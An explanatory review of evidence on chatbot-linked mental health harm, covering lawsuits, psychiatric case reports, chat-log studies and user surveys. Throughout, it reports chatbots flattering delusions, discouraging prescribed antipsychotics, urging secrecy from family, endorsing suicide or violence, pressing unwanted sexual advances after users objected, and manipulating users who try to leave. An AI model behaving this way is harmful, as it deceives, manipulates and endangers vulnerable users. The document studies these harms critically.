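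The courts have mainly dealt with procedure. In February a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 of the California suits, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over. Several of the plaintiffs are alive and suing over their own breakdowns, although MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) calls all 12 wrongful death suits. Of the eight cases the plaintiffs' lawyers described in their motion, five involved deaths and two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

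On 13 April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. OpenAI had wanted the case to wait for related proceedings in state court. Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would settle everything, because the state case concerns the killing and the federal case concerns the suicide (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

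The same day, a state judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until a hearing in May. His former girlfriend says ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her and that he used it to harass her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). Judges grant such emergency orders on a first look at the evidence.

In the Florida State University case, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The two sides were still arguing over the request in October. None of these orders decides whether a chatbot caused a death or an illness.

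### Psychiatric case reports

Psychiatrists have published a handful of detailed cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional in San Francisco, "Ms. A", who had depression, anxiety and ADHD but had never been psychotic. Badly short of sleep after a long on-call shift, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him. As the night went on, it also told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging, and that she wasn't crazy but "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced she could talk to him.

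She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her ADHD stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which she now called "Alfred". Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she became delusional again. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and it did little to encourage the new delusions. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped form her first delusions, but they take the relapse as a sign that its role might be more coincidental than causal.

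The strongest evidence of a chatbot interfering with treatment comes from a case in London. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chat transcript ran from his drug use to the emergency department. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept for a total of about five hours over six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected. ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed", suggested ways to promote his revelations, and played down the possibility that he was manic.

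ChatGPT also gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not quitting his job without a plan. But when the hospital prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he refused it. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had taken are a more likely cause of his psychosis than ChatGPT. His refusal is easier to trace to ChatGPT, because the advice is in the transcript and he cited it as his reason.

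Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report a similar case of a 19-year-old whose antipsychotic seemed not to be working. He was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called "Noah", which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors moved him to monthly injections and helped him use the chatbot less. He improved over about three months, but because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much each one helped.

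In August 2026, psychiatrists published the case of a patient of theirs, a Danish man in his twenties who had uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he built up a belief that he belonged to a secret movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT validated the belief and urged him to keep it from people who would not understand. It was still confirming the belief when he was on a hospital ward. Earlier illness and drugs cannot explain the case, because he had no personal or family history of mental illness and took no drugs. He slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch, but was under strain from an unfinished thesis and serious illness in the family.

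The hospital staff heard that he had used ChatGPT but did not follow it up. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted its author. His psychiatrist then read the full chat log and settled on a diagnosis of mania with psychotic symptoms, partly because of what it contained. He and his doctors are convinced that ChatGPT contributed to his illness. They may well be right, but a first manic episode can begin at that age under ordinary stress, and he had read about other people's chatbot delusions before he decided how to explain his own.

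Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot in the three months before she became psychotic. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so her doctors had to check for a physical illness too. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" describes such cases but is not an established diagnosis.

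### The Danish search of psychiatric records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions. To look beyond single cases, he led a group that studied the records of the 53,974 patients who had contact with one Danish region's psychiatric service between September 2022 and June 2025. The group searched all 10.7 million of their clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings.

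Only 181 notes, from 126 patients, contained one of these words. Two researchers read each note independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as for company when lonely, to talk through problems or to learn about their condition. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks.

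The 38 patients are fewer than one in a thousand of everyone in the records, but that fraction doesn't measure how often chatbots cause harm. Nobody had systematically asked patients about chatbots, so the search found only patients whose use came up and whose clinician wrote it down. Østergaard calls the result "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness*. He also thinks such notes have increased partly because staff have become more aware of the technology.

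Other features of the study could make the number too high. The researchers counted a patient if a chatbot was the subject of a delusion, as televisions and radios have long been, even if the chatbot had written nothing to encourage the belief. A patient who asked a chatbot about suicide methods may already have been suicidal. Danish privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases, so outsiders cannot check these judgements.

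### What clinicians can establish and lawsuits cannot

Lawyers write a complaint for one side, usually after the person has died or recovered. A psychiatrist examines the patient during the illness and asks about things that lawyers have reason to leave out, such as earlier episodes, relatives with bipolar disorder, drugs, medication and sleep. In Ms. A's case, this history made the stimulant and lost sleep plausible causes too; without it, the chatbot would have looked like the clear cause. Clinicians can also work out the timing fairly precisely by comparing dated messages with what the family noticed and when. In the London case, the drug use began before the long conversations.

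But patients don't tell their doctors everything. The Danish man later admitted that he had never taken the olanzapine he was given and had known what to say to be discharged. Clinicians also don't see the company's internal records, which lawyers in a lawsuit can obtain.

Neither kind of record shows what would have happened without the chatbot. Doctors can check whether a drug is causing a side effect by stopping it to see whether the symptom goes away, and sometimes by restarting it to see whether the symptom returns. That comparison doesn't work in these cases because several things changed at once. Hospital staff restricted the London patient's use of ChatGPT while also treating him, and he was no longer taking drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT and relapsed, but by then she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted her stimulant and lost sleep. Doctors also choose which cases to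 publish, and people who talk to ChatGPT all night without ill effects don't become case reports.

### Did the label predict the harm?

The assistant cases resemble those from companion products. Xia, Juliet and Noah were personas in the same sense as Dany on Character.AI or Sarai on Replika, although they took shape during the conversations and were not created by a company or character writer. The chatbot then kept playing them while the user's condition got worse. Replies that encouraged secrecy or suspicion of relatives are, if anything, better documented for the assistants. ChatGPT told the Danish man to keep his ideas to himself, and the suits allege similar replies about Adam Raine's family and Jonathan Gavalas's father.

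The lawsuits against Character.AI include allegations of sexual conversations with minors, which the Raines' allegations do not. The general assistants gave more practical help than the companion chatbots did with whatever the user had in mind, such as a suicide note, a publicity plan for a delusion or advice against a prescription. That may be because their makers train them to complete tasks.

The label therefore did not separate products linked to serious harm from those that weren't. It might still be related to how often harm occurs, but lawsuit counts cannot show whether it is, because ChatGPT has far more users than any companion app. The Danish search cannot show this either, because ChatGPT was the only product name the researchers searched for.

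A product's label also did not reliably show what people used it for. Taylor had opened a general assistant to write a novel. In a 2026 case report, psychiatrists describe "Alice", a woman in her early forties who joined an AI storytelling platform, an entertainment product, to practise her English. Six months later she was spending eight to ten hours a day with its characters. She began to hear voices that closely resembled theirs, and was seriously injured when she obeyed them.

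## Studies of real conversations

Collections of real chats cover far more people than court files and case reports. But companies keep nearly all conversations private, so researchers have mostly relied on posts, reviews and chats that users chose to share. As a result, few of the percentages they report apply to ordinary use.

### What Replika users posted on Reddit

The largest collection of conversations comes from r/replika, a Reddit forum where users of the companion app post screenshots of their chats. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) downloaded six years of public posts, up to March 2023. They used software to read the text in the images and told the speakers apart by the side of the screen each message was on. This gave them 35,390 excerpts, typically a few exchanges long, from 10,149 users.

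Two researchers read 2,000 of the excerpts and identified 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, which the team grouped into six categories. GPT-4o then applied their definitions to the rest. In all, 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) contained harmful behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Share of harmful cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated assaults, encouraging crime |
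| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Dismissing the user's feelings, controlling the user, "cheating" |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | False facts, claims to have human experiences |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults, prejudice against groups |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Promoting drug use, endorsing suicidal thoughts |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Hints that the chatbot is watching the user |

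The cases vary widely in seriousness. One counts as misinformation because Replika called the French Open a golf tournament. In another, a user revealed a plan to die the next day, and Replika replied, "Whatever you choose, do it mindfully". Self-harm and suicide account for 304 excerpts, less than 1% of the collection.

Zhang and colleagues also classified Replika's role by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. Replika was a "perpetrator" when it started the behaviour and carried it out, for example by telling a user "You're a failure". It was an "instigator" when it introduced something harmful, such as drug use, and encouraged the user to do it. When the user started the behaviour, Replika was a "facilitator" if it helped or joined in and an "enabler" if it approved or failed to object, as in the reply about dying mindfully.

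These roles help in judging the defence companies have used in the Nomi and Character.AI cases that the user steered the conversation. That defence does not hold where the chatbot started the behaviour. Enabling may be the hardest role to prevent, because doing so requires the chatbot to disagree with a user who came to it for support.

The team compared GPT-4o's coding with human coding of 2,000 excerpts. Agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The human readers found harm in 454 of the excerpts, or 22.7%, so the 29.3% figure for the whole collection may be somewhat too high.

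A bigger problem is that people post screenshots because something in them is funny, touching or alarming. Some users had also set out to provoke Replika, as in a popular challenge where they gave it imaginary weapons to see what it would do. The study therefore shows the range of things Replika wrote, with many examples of each, but not how often a typical user would have seen them. The app's models in those years were also much weaker than today's.

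### Unwanted sexual advances

Sexual misconduct was the second most common of the 13 behaviours, after misinformation, with 1,678 excerpts. Zhang and colleagues counted sexual messages as misconduct if the user had objected or was under age, among other cases. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) also found complaints of sexual misconduct in reviews of Replika on the Google Play Store. The researchers collected 154,315 reviews in English from September 2017 to October 2023, removed very short and very long ones, and kept the 35,105 with a negative tone. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment, then read all of these and kept 800.

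In 177 of the reviews, users complained that Replika persisted after they objected. Another 106 were about Replika sending unsolicited sexual images or requesting pictures of the user. In 85, the app's controls failed, and the advances continued after users voted down the messages, told the chatbot to stop or set the relationship to "friend" or "brother". Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

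Another 93 reviewers said Replika started flirting with them and then asked them to pay to continue, which looked to them like a sales technique. One said it offered blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message. The researchers had no transcripts to check these accounts against, but it is hard to see how a user could have provoked such an offer so early.

Such complaints never made up more than 3% of a month's reviews. That percentage doesn't measure how many users received unwanted advances, because most people who dislike an app never review it. GPT-3.5 screened the full set of reviews and the researchers read only those it flagged, so they would have missed any complaints it didn't flag.

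The complaints rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's characters became able to send sexual selfies, and peaked that December, before the press covered the subject. They fell after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. Other things may also have changed in those months, but the timing suggests that the company's decisions strongly affected how often users met this behaviour.

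### How companion apps answer a goodbye

To measure a rate, researchers need conversations that nobody selected for being interesting. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors started the conversations themselves for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of chats with real users, 11% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

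They then tested six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four messages from each side, GPT-4o said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers saved the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each app. No human user took part, although the paper's abstract describes the exchanges as "1,200 real farewells". Two coders judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

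PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average for these five is 37.4%, and the sixth app, Flourish, gave none. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the character would suffer or hinted at something the user would miss. In about one in eight, the character tried to stop the user from leaving, for example by grabbing their arm.

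The researchers tested every app the same way, so these figures estimate how often manipulation occurs, but only in short chats with a new account or character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they chose popular characters shown on the screen, so the results depend partly on what those characters' writers had written. The coders also defined manipulation broadly, counting remarks like "You're leaving already?" that a person might make out of politeness.

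A public benefit corporation runs Flourish and markets it as a "wellness buddy". The app had no advertising or paid extras at the time. Its score shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them, but Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways to tell which difference explains the score. The audit also could not show whether the manipulative replies came from training, a company's instructions or the characters' descriptions.

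De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

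| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
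| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five types of manipulative reply kept people chatting longer, and hinting at one more thing worked best. People stayed out of curiosity or to express annoyance, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. In a sample of 250 chats that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even to a character that had grabbed them. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of chatting as after 15.

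The effects are small, at most about 80 seconds. Some of the difference comes from ordinary politeness, since the hint practically required an answer and the neutral reply closed the conversation. The participants were also paid adults meeting Jessie for the first time, so the experiments don't show how such replies affect a lonely person who gets them every night. But people who saw the hint were no more inclined to quit than people who saw the neutral reply, so companies have little commercial reason to remove the hint, the most effective tactic.

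### Chat logs from delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user's false belief and a chatbot's agreement reinforce each other over a long series of messages, so a few screenshots or a five-message test cannot capture it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some answered a public call for volunteers who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the study is mainly about a general-purpose assistant.

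The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, which is why delusions appear in all 19. They defined 28 features to look for and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label every message. When people labelled a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority's with a kappa of 0.57, almost as high as the agreement among the people themselves (0.61). Agreement varied greatly between features. It was only 0.08, barely better than chance, for whether the chatbot had exaggerated its own abilities, so the results for that feature are unreliable.

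Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that means being untruthful or acting against the user's interest. It appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages under the study's broad definition, which includes summing up what the user has just said, as good therapists also do. More tellingly, the chatbots gave the user or the user's ideas grand importance in 37.5% of their messages. They claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%.

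Expressions of romantic interest and claims of sentience tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Once either side had expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. These expressions may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a long conversation may also be more likely to make them.

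The researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10% (about seven messages). They discouraged violence in 17% of the violent cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33% and 17%. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, "do it with her beside you".

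Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without becoming deluded, so their figures cannot show how common spirals are, or whether the chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter other users. Newer models may respond better. Transluce, a research organisation that tested 77 model variants with simulated users, reported in August 2026 that recent models had improved significantly at responding to users who were obviously in crisis, though they still sometimes handled roleplay about suicide poorly.

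### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Only the companies can search all their users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have chats that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, this is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

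The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together. They are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. If its system wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 of the 800 million users as possibly psychotic, the resulting 400,000 false alarms would account for most of the 560,000. The system could also miss many people who never mention their symptoms or who describe them indirectly.

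Even perfect counts would not show how ChatGPT had affected these people. Some of any group of 800 million will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them will tell a chatbot. Emotional reliance is a little different, because a person cannot become attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI looks for attachment that interferes with relationships, obligations or well-being, but it has not let outsiders check how it applies that test.

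OpenAI published the estimates along with evidence that its safeguards were improving. It said an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Clinicians found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A year later, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Automated counts also don't show what happened in each case. Finding out requires people to read the conversations, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

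### Why deaths among users cannot alone show cause

Suppose that a companion app has 20 million users, roughly the number Kentucky's complaint gives for Character.AI, and that the suicide rate among people like them is 9 per 100,000 a year. Even if the app has no effect at all, about 1,800 of its users will die by suicide each year:

20,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 1,800

That is almost five deaths a day. If one in ten of these people had told a character about their despair, there would be 180 transcripts a year in which someone discussed suicide with a chatbot and then died. Some would contain terrible replies, because chatbots sometimes write them, including to people who survive.

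If the app raised the risk of suicide by 10%, it would cause 180 additional deaths a year. That would be a disaster, but it would be very hard to see in the total because nobody knows the underlying rate for these users. The rate could be lower than 9 per 100,000 because many are young, or higher because many are lonely or depressed. An error of one death per 100,000 changes the expected total by 200, which is more than the app's effect. For the same reason, the total could not reveal an app that prevented 180 deaths.

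A chatbot message encouraging suicide is a serious failure whatever the overall rate, and a transcript may show that the message influenced someone's decision.

To find out whether an app raises the suicide rate, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. They would have to link the company's records of who used the app, when and how heavily to registers of deaths and hospital treatment, and account for earlier mental illness. The groups would need to be very large. At a rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a million non-users would have about 90. If the rate were 50% higher among users, a million of them would have about 135, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If it were 10% higher, they would have about 99, and chance could easily explain the difference. Researchers could detect a smaller percentage increase in hospital visits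 for self-harm, because these are much more common than suicides.

Even a clear difference could arise because people who are getting worse turn to chatbots. Dated records would help, since researchers could compare a person's use in the days before a crisis with the same person's use in calmer months. Researchers could learn more from records of changes that a company introduced for some users before others, such as a new safeguard or a limit on session length. If the company chose the first group at random, a later difference in self-harm between the groups would be strong evidence that the change caused it.

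Companies already hold the usage half of this data. Some Character.AI users have donated their transcripts to survey researchers, but millions of users will never volunteer. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers and public health authorities anonymised records of harmful incidents, including borderline ones that ended without reported harm. Such records would show which conversations tend to go wrong. But to link them to deaths or hospital visits, someone would have to match users to their medical records before removing the names. That would require strict privacy protection and probably a legal mandate.

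## Surveys and interviews with users

Chat logs rarely show how many friends a user has, how the user felt the morning after a chat, or whether the user thinks the chatbot has helped. Researchers have to ask users about these things, and the accuracy of the answers depends on users' memory and honesty.

### How many teenagers use chatbots for company

Common Sense Media (2026), an online safety group, surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

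Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company vary much more. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) covers American teenagers. The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people in 16 countries, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). NPR describes a survey of 5,500 American pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental health group.

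| Survey | Ages | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Casual conversation | 16% |
| Gallup, published November 2026 | 15–22 | As a companion | 33% |
| JED Foundation, reported October 2026 | 9–17 | Schoolwork, and also company or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two thirds |

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. A 15-year-old told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. JED's broad category would include him, but he might not say he had a companion. Use may also have grown in the year after Pew's survey. Teenagers don't differ much from adults on the narrower question. In February 2026, 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research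 Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

Most children don't seem dependent on AI. Zimmermann reports in *New Youth Research Identifies Signs of AI Dependency* that 80% of children in the Common Sense Media survey said it would not be hard to go without AI for a month, but 42% of daily users said it would be. The daily users who said this were roughly one in ten of all the children surveyed. The question covered every kind of AI, so some of them may have been thinking of using it for homework.

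### The Stanford study of Character.AI users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. This team is different from the one that studied Replika screenshots. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those who had used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. According to the paper, 237 people also donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions, though the university's announcement gives the number of donors as 244.

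The survey measured four main things:

- **Well-being:** the average of six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.
- **Intensity of use:** seven questions, such as how long people chatted each day and whether they would be sorry to lose the chatbots.
- **Self-disclosure:** seven questions about how comfortable people felt telling chatbots personal things.
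- **Close network:** how many relatives and friends people could talk to about private matters.

Only 11.8% of the participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described the relationship in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the donated sessions, 80.3% involved emotional or social support and 68% included romantic roleplay. Emotional support also appeared in about 80% of the conversations of people who said they came mainly for entertainment.

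The true gap between motive and use is probably smaller. The survey allowed only one main reason, so someone who came for both fun and company had to leave one out. The question about how people would describe the relationship included "friend" and "partner" among its examples, which may have prompted those answers. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), shows that the support category included some fiction, such as a user asking a wise being how to carry on their legacy during a conflict. Donors were not typical either, as they were more open with chatbots and had lower well-being than people who kept their chats private.

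Even so, the study supports what the court cases suggested about labels. Many people who say they use a chatbot for entertainment also tell it about their personal troubles, sometimes through a character.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70) than people who used them as intensively for other reasons. For comparison, single people scored 0.47 lower than people in relationships. The gap was smaller when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions (0.32) or their donated chats (0.27).

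When the researchers controlled for people's close networks instead of their intensity of use, the gap fell to 0.22, with a confidence interval that reached almost to zero. This would be expected if part of the gap arose because companionship users already had fewer people to talk to.

Across the sample as a whole, heavier use went with higher well-being, but this link disappeared among people who came mainly for companionship. In the model, well-being rises by 0.30 for each standard deviation of intensity of use, but the rise is 0.31 smaller for the companionship group. The heaviest users in that group therefore had about the same well-being as the lightest.

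The pattern for self-disclosure was less reassuring. Companionship users who disclosed more to chatbots had clearly lower well-being, by about 0.30 for each standard deviation increase in disclosure. They may have disclosed more because they already felt worse, since the most personal messages often dealt with emotional distress, and 18% dealt with suicidal thoughts. Both patterns rest on only about 133 people who chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and neither was statistically significant under the study's other measures of companionship.

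The paper's figures show that among people with small social networks, heavier chatbot use went with higher well-being. In its model, well-being is 0.36 higher for each additional standard deviation of intensity for someone whose network is one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 higher for someone whose network is one standard deviation larger. Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), reports instead that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks, which these figures do not support. People with few close contacts did have lower well-being on average, and they were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship.

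Zhang and colleagues found that having a large social network made less difference to the well-being of heavy users, and they suggest that chatbots may be weakening the benefits of friendship. Chatbots might also be making up for some of what isolated people lack, and a single survey is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers did test whether using chatbots for companionship in particular made up for a small network, and found no sign that it did.

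### How loneliness can drive use

Other surveys found similar links. Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a companion were lonelier than those who did not. In the JED survey, pupils who turned to AI when distressed were more likely to have poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Both organisations warned that they could not tell whether the AI use or the problems came first. The suicidal thoughts may well have begun before a child first used a chatbot.

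Companion app use and loneliness can be linked even when the app does no harm. For example, suppose 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely and a companion app has no effect on anyone. Lonely people have more reason to try it, so 40% of them do, compared with 10% of the others.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the app | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Don't use it | 120 | 720 | 14% |

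If 80 of an app's 160 users were lonely, compared with 14% of non-users, a survey would find that users were about three and a half times as likely to be lonely. If the app ended the loneliness of 20 of those 80 users, 37.5% of its users would still be lonely, and the app would still look harmful even though it had helped.

Self-selection can also hide harm. People who felt worse and deleted the app after a week could not take part in the Stanford study, which required more than a month of use. Half of its participants had used Character.AI for over a year, so many presumably liked it. The study also excluded anyone under 18, the age group in the best-known lawsuits against the company.

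Researchers can try to separate these influences by measuring more about each person. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes of the MIT Media Lab surveyed 404 regular companion users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of people's social networks and problematic use were better predictors. But if heavy use leads to problematic use in some people, part of its effect on loneliness would be attributed to problematic use instead.

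### What repeated surveys add

Surveying the same people several times can show whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, for conversation, company or advice on life decisions, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

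People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. This is better evidence of harm than a link in a single survey, because earlier loneliness cannot fully explain a later rise in loneliness.

However, the result depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. They asked about emotional isolation in a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure captures a more stable view of oneself, which a chatbot is less likely to change. That is plausible, but answers to a single question are also less reliable. Folk and Dunn call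 their analysis exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions.

The order of events does not prove that one caused the other. A slowly failing marriage might lead someone to start confiding in a chatbot in spring and leave them feeling isolated by summer. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and moves, but no questionnaire covers everything that might make a person lonely. More than half of the participants also missed at least one of the four surveys, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

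### Signs of overreliance

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied teenagers' chatbot use in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and narrowed them to 3,930 that seemed relevant to teenagers and contained usable quotations. The people posting described finding comfort, exploring who they were and practising for difficult conversations. They also described becoming dependent, seeing less of other people and falling behind at school.

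Some users felt guilty about leaving a character or grieved when it changed, although they knew it was artificial. This is another reason to doubt that labelling a chatbot as AI will prevent attachment. The study cannot show how common such problems are, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse. They also relied on a language model to guess which writers were aged 13 to 17, from clues such as mentions of parents and exams.

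The role a companion plays may also matter. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted companions described in seven Reddit communities into ten roles, including soulmate, coach and guardian. They then looked for signs of behavioural addiction, such as using the chatbot to manage mood, feeling anxious without it, or failing to quit. Romantic companions were often associated with managing mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to everyday life came up more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

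This is surprising because a coach sounds safer than a romantic companion. People whose lives are already disordered may be more likely to look for a coach, so the role may not be the cause. The researchers inferred these signs from what people wrote, without diagnosing anyone, and used only popular posts from the large Character.AI community. Still, the result is some reason to think that rules covering only romantic companions would miss some people at risk.

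In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished emotional overreliance from relational harm and measured them separately. They defined emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other support or weakens a person's own judgement, and relational harm as bad consequences of the relationship, such as distress or withdrawal from other people. They examined 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, after removing those that consisted only of storytelling.

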